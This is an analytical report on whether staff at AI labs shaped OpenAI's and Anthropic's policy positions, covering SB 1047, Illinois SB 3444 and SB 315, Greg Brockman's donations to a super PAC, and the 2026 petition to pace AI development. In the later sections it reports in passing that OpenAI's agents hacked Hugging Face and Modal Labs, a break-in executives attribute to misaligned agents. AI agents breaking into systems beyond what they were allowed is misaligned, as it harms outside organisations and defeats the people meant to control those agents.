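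These questions can also miss influence that leaves no public trace. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, but the public learned of it only in April, according to The Next Web. Executives might likewise decide not to oppose a bill because they expect their researchers to object. Outsiders would then see only that the company had taken no position, with no visible change that staff opinion might explain.

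## What happened when staff opposed their employer's position on a bill?

OpenAI's staff have objected to its position on an AI safety bill at least twice. In 2024, some publicly supported a California bill, but the company continued to oppose it. In the spring of 2026, others complained privately about its support for an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from lawsuits. By mid-May, OpenAI had disowned that protection and endorsed a stricter bill. Its staff may have contributed to the reversal, but the Illinois bill's sponsor had said a month earlier that the protection was unlikely to survive.

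### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Under the final text, developers had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They also had to:

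- write, publish and follow a safety plan
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could reach $10 million.

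On August 21, 2024, a week before the final votes, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle AI's risks to national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. He added that leaving California wouldn't exempt a company from the bill, because it applied to anyone doing business there.

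Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered Kwon within days. They wrote that they had joined the company to help make powerful AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. They pointed out that Sam Altman had often called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill to support. They did not think California could wait for Congress, which could still override the state's law later. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

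Saunders and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, but some signers of the next letter still worked there. On September 9, over a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, writing in a personal capacity, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that companies could feasibly test for these dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. Kwon had told OpenAI's staff that they were free to sign.

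Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Neither objection concerned the feasibility of safety tests, which researchers are well placed to judge. Politico attributes the veto partly to OpenAI's lobbyists, but Newsom was also under pressure from Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California, who opposed the bill too.

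### Did any company move in 2024?

Anthropic's position did change. In July 2024, it told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended the bill. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than prescribe precautions, and it objected to a planned state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted many of its requests in August. He dropped the agency, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

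Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. His letter had the same date as Kwon's, 19 days before the staff letter, so the staff letter cannot have prompted it. Anthropic's employees may have argued for the bill inside the company, but the changes to the bill are enough to explain why Anthropic became more favourable, since it had asked for changes and got much of what it wanted.

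OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 to the end, and no public evidence shows that any company changed its position because of its staff. The employees who signed addressed their appeal to the governor, not their employers, and did not threaten to leave. OpenAI let its employees sign, which avoided a second dispute over whether they could speak.

### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that some of its staff disliked. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it on February 4, 2026. The bill would protect AI developers from being sued over certain disasters if they met set conditions.

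The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

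A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it:

- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- published a safety plan and followed it before releasing the model
- published a summary of its safety assessments when it released the model

Victims can ordinarily sue a company whose carelessness injures them, but SB 3444 would have shielded a developer from such lawsuits unless its carelessness amounted to recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law typically doesn't consider a company's state of mind when the company does something highly dangerous (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Oddly, the bill's threshold also meant that if an accident did little damage to property, victims could sue for negligence if it injured 99 people but not if it injured 100.

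The publishing conditions were easy to meet. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between its new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a suitable safety plan would also count as complying if it accepted the European Union's code of practice or let a US federal agency test its models. OpenAI had done both, and in August 2025 it had asked Newsom to accept much the same substitutes in California. That resemblance fits Cunningham's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

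OpenAI's support became widely known on April 9, when Wired reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of the global affairs team had testified for the bill. She argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. Company spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

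Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told Munis that the bill would be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

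### OpenAI changes sides

Transformer reported that some OpenAI employees were disappointed that the company had backed SB 3444. It also reported, based on one unnamed employee's account, that staff complained to the global affairs team in the same period. How many employees objected, and exactly when, is not public.

In the week of May 11, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did not support the shield. Miller (2026) reported this that Friday in *It's just a bill*, on Capitol Fax, a site that covers Illinois politics. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and could help align state rules with national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the shield and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

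This is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 offered developers protection from lawsuits if they published safety plans, but did not require them to publish anything. Without that protection, the bill would have done little more than forbid false statements in the certificates that some developers had to file. OpenAI could have supported publishing safety plans without wanting the protection, but a bill that made publication a condition of immunity was a strange way to pursue that goal.

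OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the successor to the bill that Anthropic was already supporting. SB 315's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2028, they must also hire independent auditors to check their compliance every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also protects whistleblowers but gives victims no new right to sue.

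The table compares the three bills.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 3444, Illinois | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | Mass casualties | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage threshold | $500 million | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Main effect | Duty to take reasonable care and keep a means of shutdown | Protection from lawsuits in return for publishing safety documents | Duty to publish a safety framework and report incidents |
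| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | None | From 2028 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported, then disowned the shield | Supported |
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Opposed | Supported |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never left committee | Signed, July 2026 |

SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Parts of the industry had opposed the bill's audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the whole bill, so OpenAI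 broke with part of the industry by endorsing it.

### How well does the reversal fit staff pressure?

Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for SB 3444 in the weeks after employees expressed disappointment, which is consistent with employees having influenced the decision. But OpenAI had begun to adjust its message by mid-April, when a spokesperson told Politico that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 contained no such penalties. Without dates for the employees' complaints, nobody outside the company can tell whether they came before that statement.

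Only part of OpenAI's new position matches what staff are known to have wanted. Staff disliked the company's support for a bill with a liability shield, and OpenAI later disowned the shield. The more surprising half of the reversal was its support for SB 315 and compulsory audits, but no published account describes staff asking for either.

OpenAI has not credited its staff. A spokesperson told Transformer in May that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that the company would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. After the law passed, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described it as a step in his plan for matching state laws and listed independent audits among the plan's essential elements (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). An OpenAI opinion piece in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, called the law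 "reverse federalism in action", using Lehane's name for the plan. These statements do not rule out pressure from staff.

Other labs offer no useful comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic were the most prominent developers with declared positions on SB 3444, according to PPC Land, and Anthropic had opposed it. Build American AI, the non-profit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, also endorsed SB 315 shortly after the bill passed. The group has no frontier researchers who might leave, so political circumstances alone might produce this kind of shift. But OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC, and the non-profit may just have followed OpenAI's lead.

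### What else could explain it?

The liability shield was already unlikely to pass. On April 14, Politico reported that Cunningham had written in an email that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. Experts told Munis the same week that SB 3444 would probably not pass. The Secure AI Project, a group that supported the rival bill, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, did not mention the shield's conditions. That omission may have increased the opposition, but legislators would still have noticed the result.

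The bill's official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then on May 22 sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started in February. OpenAI therefore gave up very little when it disowned the shield. A commenter on Miller's post thought the technology press had missed an ordinary tactic, in which a bill's backers start with the wording they would most like in order to leave room for negotiation. If so, OpenAI may never have expected the full shield to survive.

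**The press coverage was damaging.** Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". His criticism could have influenced OpenAI even if every employee had approved of the bill. Press criticism is also hard to separate from staff pressure, because OpenAI's staff may have learned of the testimony from Wired's report and then put pressure on the company themselves.

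Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that would have benefited from the same shield, told legislators it was a bad idea. This made it harder for OpenAI to present the provision as reasonable. It also gave unhappy OpenAI researchers a rival employer whose position they preferred. Anthropic could have influenced OpenAI through staff, legislators or both, but there is no direct evidence of either.

**OpenAI says it wanted matching state laws.** This accounts well for its decision to drop the shield. Neither California nor New York had enacted one, so it would have made Illinois an exception, while SB 315 followed their laws closely. It does not explain why OpenAI had supported SB 3444 when a bill much closer to those laws was already before the Illinois legislature.

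Nathan Calvin of Encode AI doubts that OpenAI had been following a plan all along. He told Politico that everything it did before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". He would also have predicted that OpenAI would push for Illinois to copy the California and New York laws without adding audits. A company that mainly wanted identical state laws had good reason to do that.

Accepting the audits may still have been sensible for OpenAI. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a House bill, shows that audits were part of the Illinois proposals from early on. To remove them, OpenAI would have had to fight the sponsors and safety groups just after its embarrassment over SB 3444. By accepting them, it gained credit for supporting a strong bill and would not face an audit until 2028, when Congress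 might already have passed a national law. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard includes audits at least as rigorous.

The poor prospects of SB 3444 and the plan for matching laws are probably enough to explain why OpenAI abandoned the shield. Staff may have influenced how it did so. The company could have said nothing and let the bill die in committee, but it told the Senate in writing that it did not support the provision. That public disavowal would have reassured unhappy employees, but also legislators and journalists.

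### Why 2026 went differently

The 2024 protest was larger and far more public than the one in 2026, but only the 2026 protest preceded a change in OpenAI's position. The main difference was that OpenAI had more to lose in 2024. Supporting SB 1047 would have meant accepting a duty of care, a shutdown requirement and a first fine of up to $10 million for a model costing $100 million. In 2026, staff objected to a benefit that OpenAI was unlikely to get. SB 315, the bill it supported instead, caps the first fine at $1 million and resembles laws that California and New York had already passed.

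OpenAI came to accept only some of what its staff had supported in California. It accepted yearly audits, which had been part of SB 1047, but SB 315 omits the earlier bill's general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. An employee who signed the 2024 letter could welcome the company's new position and still consider it too weak.

Opposition was also less likely to succeed in Illinois. Newsom had been open to the industry's arguments in 2024, and companies that opposed SB 1047 needed only his veto. Pritzker, however, wanted a law, and when he signed SB 315 he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profited from a lack of regulation. Lehane had already accepted that Illinois would regulate AI, so OpenAI had more to gain from shaping the law than from fighting it.

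Staff also raised their objections at different stages. The 2024 letter appeared after the California legislature had passed SB 1047 and nearly three weeks after Kwon put OpenAI's opposition in writing. By then, the company could have changed its position only by publicly contradicting itself while the governor was considering the bill. In Illinois, SB 3444 was still in committee and a better bill was available, so OpenAI could switch its support before either chamber voted on the shield.

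## Did OpenAI's staff change its president's political spending?

Staff probably helped persuade Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, not to give a second $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. The evidence of staff influence is better here than for the company's reversal in Illinois, because journalists obtained internal messages from the days before Brockman told staff he planned no more donations. But the payment was more than two months late by then, and the super PAC had enough money to continue without it.

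### Who pays for Leading the Future, and what it wants

Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, backed the political network Leading the Future when it launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would spend $100 million on supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. It includes a super PAC that supports Democrats, Think Big, and one that supports Republicans, American Mission. Two strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe OpenAI's Chris Lehane picked Vlasto, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

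The $100 million included promised donations. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that the main super PAC had received $75.8 million by June 30, 2026. Nearly all of it came from Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each, and from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave a combined $50 million. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo.

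Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). In 2025, it and its sister non-profit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI asked the White House for much the same thing that year, so its president's donations and its own lobbying at first served similar aims.

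By June 2026, OpenAI's policy positions and its president's political spending had diverged, most obviously over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI now supported the act as a model for the whole country, while Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Leading the Future also endorsed the act that spring but continued to oppose him.

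Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June, although groups that favour AI safeguards had spent more than $19 million supporting him. So his opponents can't have beaten him simply by outspending his supporters. They may have meant their advertising as a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of acting on AI safety.

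### From the first complaints to June 11

In February 2026, Leading the Future told the New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, completing the $50 million it had said they would give. Some OpenAI staff were already complaining about the donations. Gold reported that Lehane set out the company's policy against funding super PACs in a February 12 memo to employees, but the memo did not restrict Brockman's personal donations.

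That month, Brockman told Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's mission of bringing the benefits of AI to everyone, according to Obsolete. Whatever the memo said, an employee who disliked Leading the Future could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's president was spending money to advance the company's cause.

No second payment had come by the end of March. In the spring, journalists and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, began to expose Build American AI's methods. They revealed its agency's offers to influencers and found that it had also paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said it had not known about this and had ended the arrangement.

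OpenAI's staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Around that time, he told one reporter that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", and another that he had advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way". Brockman himself told the Wall Street Journal in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

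On June 1, Jason Kwon showed employees a blog post that OpenAI published later that day. The post disowned outside political groups and said that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. It also said that groups campaigning on AI should not astroturf, or pass off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was responsible for several anonymous accounts on X. One of the accounts posed as a violent opponent of AI.

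Some staff were pleased with the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show it to congressional staff. But the Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the super PAC.

The statement did not say whether Brockman would pay the other $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026, Semafor) reported that staff went on discussing the super PAC in internal messages for ten days. The messages included a warning that researchers might leave for Anthropic.

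Brockman replied on June 11 on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". That wording left him free to donate again, and he did not ask for the first donation back or criticise how the group had spent it.

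He did not announce the decision publicly. In mid-July, Fearn was still describing the $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment. The New York Times revealed the decision on September 30, and Lovely's account of the messages followed two days later. Staff at OpenAI therefore knew about the decision more than three months before the politicians the super PAC was trying to influence did.

### Staff money on the other side

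Some employees also gave money to an opposing super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. It launched on June 18 with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) described it as having $5 million, but it reported receiving only about $742,000 by the end of June. The rest may have been promised but not yet paid. Two OpenAI employees gave $205,000 of the money received, more than a quarter.

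By mid-July, seven current employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He told Wired that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores.

The table sets the known gifts beside the money that Brockman withheld.

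| Donations by OpenAI staff | Amount | Share of the withheld $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| To Guardrails Alliance | $215,000 | 0.9% |
| To Dream NYC | $200,000 | 0.8% |
| Directly to three congressional candidates | about $220,000 | 0.9% |
| Total | about $635,000 | 2.5% |

The candidates are Bores, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Other counts of the direct gifts differ because they cover different dates and candidates. Mission Local found $86,000 from 16 OpenAI employees to Bores and $93,000 from 17 to Wiener. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $300,000 from OpenAI staff to all federal campaigns by the end of March. It warned that the filings contain mistakes, such as $17,500 from someone who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

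By any of these counts, Brockman's decision kept far more money out of Leading the Future than his employees gave to its opponents. The staff money came from very few people, and Cerón Uribe alone gave about two-thirds of the total in the table.

A dollar given directly to a candidate can be worth more than a dollar given to a super PAC, since the campaign can spend it on staff, rallies or other needs. But federal law limits an individual's donations to a candidate to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election together. Several OpenAI researchers gave the maximum to both Bores and Wiener, according to records collected by Transformer. They included Wolfe, Julie Steele and Leo Gao, who all later spoke publicly about the need to slow AI development or to be able to slow it.

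Anthropic's employees gave more. They had given candidates over $880,000 by the end of March. Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May to Public First, a political committee that supports AI safeguards, and five of his employees gave it a combined $2.2 million. An OpenAI researcher who objected to Brockman's donations could therefore see that leaders at the company most likely to hire them were funding the candidates the researcher preferred.

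### Why did Brockman stop?

Lovely's source said that staff pressure was part of the reason for the decision and that Brockman also had his own concerns. This is a weaker claim than the headline's "forced", and it fits the other evidence better. Brockman had told a newspaper in May that he disagreed with some of the spending, and a month later he told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction it was causing them.

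Brockman's payment was due by March 31, two months before the June messages, so those messages cannot explain why he missed the deadline. The complaints in February might explain it, or he might have begun to doubt the group's tactics. He might also simply have been late, in which case the argument in June led him to decide not to pay.

Brockman's message is still unusually good evidence, because the reason he gave his colleagues was about them. If he had merely lost interest, he could have let the promise lapse without telling them, just as he didn't tell the public. Staff pressure is the most obvious reason for telling employees.

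The messages are weaker evidence of what he would have done if nobody had complained. Someone who has already decided to save $25 million can win goodwill by saying he did it because of his colleagues' feelings. The messages also leave out anything he discussed in person with Sam Altman, with the company's lawyers or with Anna, whose money made up half of the first gift. Whoever passed them on may have picked the ones that made staff look most influential.

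Someone at OpenAI raised the possibility most likely to worry its executives, that researchers would leave for Anthropic. That warning is not evidence that anyone was about to resign, or that Brockman thought they were. Researchers have enough bargaining power to make the threat plausible, but no published account names one who left OpenAI over the donations.

Brockman had other reasons to withdraw. Build American AI's fake accounts were embarrassing for anyone associated with it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to persuade state governments that it supported strong safety laws. Having a president who paid to defeat the author of one of those laws made that harder. Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that campaigns for companies to disclose their political spending. He told Fearn that executives' contributions can pose "a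 serious risk to a company".

Andreessen and Horowitz offer a rough comparison. They were linked to the same bad publicity but do not employ frontier researchers who might leave, and by June their side had paid its $50 million. One would expect this if OpenAI's staff had changed its president's spending. But Andreessen and Horowitz's goals also differed from OpenAI's. Their firm still opposed most state AI laws, so they had less reason to be unhappy with the group.

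Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to Brockman's reversal. The group benefits from that account, and the publicly known gifts to it came too late to have caused the decision. It launched a week after Brockman wrote to staff, and the press reported its donors from OpenAI in July. If donations influenced him at all, they were more likely the direct gifts to Bores and Wiener, some of which were already in federal records.

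Staff pressure probably helped stop the second donation, but this concession was easier to win than a change in lobbying. One couple could make the decision, it saved them $25 million, and OpenAI did not have to accept a new law or delay a product.

### What difference did the missing money make?

The second payment would have increased the super PAC's funds by about a third. But Leading the Future was not short of money when Brockman withdrew. By June, it and its affiliates had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertising and had tens of millions left. The decision came too late to help Bores, who lost his primary less than two weeks after Brockman's message.

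The group kept spending through the autumn. On September 16, it announced another $2 million for Republican Senate candidates, and by late October it was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. It had focused on primaries, where it expected its money to have more effect, and had spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

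Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, drawing on Wired, reported that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost in November, though most of its money had gone to candidates who were already expected to win. Its Republican arm had spent more than $2 million on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

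Several of the Republicans backed by Public First, Leading the Future's opponent, also lost. Democrats did well across the country, so another $25 million might not have saved Leading the Future's candidates. But the group plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign and could have kept the money for that, so withholding it may matter more then than it did in 2026.

A public withdrawal by Brockman might have done more than the loss of his money to change what legislators thought OpenAI wanted. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wanted, because the company's leaders funded it. If so, a legislator could hear OpenAI's own lobbyists ask for mandatory testing and discount the request. The June 1 statement gave staff something to show those offices. Brockman's decision would have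 been more convincing, but he didn't tell them about it for more than three months.

Theodore Schleifer of the New York Times, who helped break the story of the withdrawal, has said that a company can benefit from the confusion by disowning an executive's personal donation when it is embarrassing and taking credit for it when it is convenient. One OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, replied to such suspicions that Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". That may have been true by 2026, but it doesn't mean congressional offices could tell the two apart.

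Even people inside the network seem to have blurred the distinction between OpenAI's money and the Brockmans'. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI named OpenAI as a funder, which the company denied. He later wrote to Transformer that the funders dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF [Leading the Future] which funds my crew". Leamer's statement and OpenAI's denial could both be accurate if the Brockmans' money reached Build American AI through Leading the Future and Leamer thought of it as OpenAI's. Build American AI's donors are not public, so outsiders can't check.

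Brockman's withdrawal may also have had a downside for the employees who wanted it, because a donor who stops giving has less influence. In the spring, while the group could still hope for his second payment, it and Build American AI became friendlier to the state laws that OpenAI supported. Transformer attributed this partly to the difficulty of pleasing both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. By October, Build American AI was running ads urging Congress to pass a national standard instead of letting states write their own rules.

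## Did the petition and resignations of 2026 change what companies ask for?

OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for more in the autumn of 2026 than they had in June. By the end of November, OpenAI wanted international standards for when AI development should slow or stop, and Anthropic's chief executive wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Staff had been asking for ways to control the pace of development, and they probably helped make these requests happen sooner. But the break-in at Hugging Face explains at least as much of the change, and executives had backed the staff petition from the start.

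### A petition the companies helped to write

Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development almost eight weeks before its employees did in *Pacing the Frontier*. On June 4, the company argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It planned to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. OpenAI wrote the same week that democratic governments, not companies alone, must ultimately set the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that governments were too slow for this.

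On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The petition came out a week later, and both companies had endorsed it by the next day. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Anthropic said that its chief executive had signed and that its research in June had pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would have to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

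On July 29, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. He also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who has often spoken for the company on policy, signed the petition. It was therefore partly company lobbying, and it asked the government to act without asking the companies to change anything. Anthropic's endorsement repeated what the company had said in June. OpenAI's went a little further than its June agenda, which focused on monitoring self-improving AI and had less on how to slow it.

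### OpenAI's requests of September 9

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8. The next day, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules for the most capable models. OpenAI had already asked Congress in June to make federal testing compulsory, but several of Lehane's other requests went beyond that agenda:

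- international standards for when and how development should slow or stop, even if that delayed more capable models
- a duty on developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour
- a duty to notify any organisation whose systems a developer's models break into during testing
- four California bills that had passed the legislature and were waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's decision

One of the bills, SB 813, would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, which could stop someone from using AI to develop a biological weapon. SB 1119 concerns children who use companion chatbots.

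Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before. He wrote that the company had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

He also now wanted states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted, whereas in October 2025 he had asked the White House to help override state laws on frontier safety. He did not mention pre-emption, but he did not withdraw OpenAI's June request for it either.

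The endorsements came too late to change the bills' wording, but they could still influence Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage in 2024. OpenAI's October letter to him backed shutdown controls and yearly audits, two measures from SB 1047 that its employees had supported against the company's wishes.

### Could Coxon's resignation have prompted the post?

OpenAI had evidently settled much of the content of this blog post before Coxon resigned, even if it wrote the post itself in a day. Lehane refers to a plan for reporting misalignment incidents that OpenAI had announced the week before. He says the company had "recently signaled" its support for SB 1119 and had already argued in California for a duty to notify hacked organisations. OpenAI would probably also have needed more than a day to reverse its position on other bills.

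Coxon's resignation may have affected when OpenAI endorsed the California bills. It was already attracting worldwide attention, which gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible that week. But the bills were on the governor's desk, so early September was a sensible time to endorse them anyway.

Lehane does name one researcher as an influence. He quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who had signed the petition and had called for "extreme caution" in an essay published before Coxon's announcement. Pachocki is part of OpenAI's leadership, so his example is better evidence that senior researchers can influence the global affairs team than that ordinary employees can. Lehane's official explanation also depends on researchers, because they measure a jump in capabilities and tell the rest of the company what it means.

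### Amodei's first essay and its supporters

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the petition, whose signers had asked for the ability to slow down later. Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, without stopping training. He argued that they should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so.

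His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from governments. Third, the US and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He proposed four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to the New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

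Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff petition, which he linked to.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. On September 13, he added that companies did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before acting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right".

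Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, was more reserved. He thought the direction was correct but that the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The journalist Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Hassabis connected the essay to his July proposal for an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release.

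That week, staff had been pressing executives for a pause. At an employee meeting after Coxon resigned, Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, two people who attended told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times. He said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. He was responding directly to his employees' main demand, so they may well have influenced what he said. But he wrote on September 12 that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the discussion had started before Coxon left.

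### The White House accord

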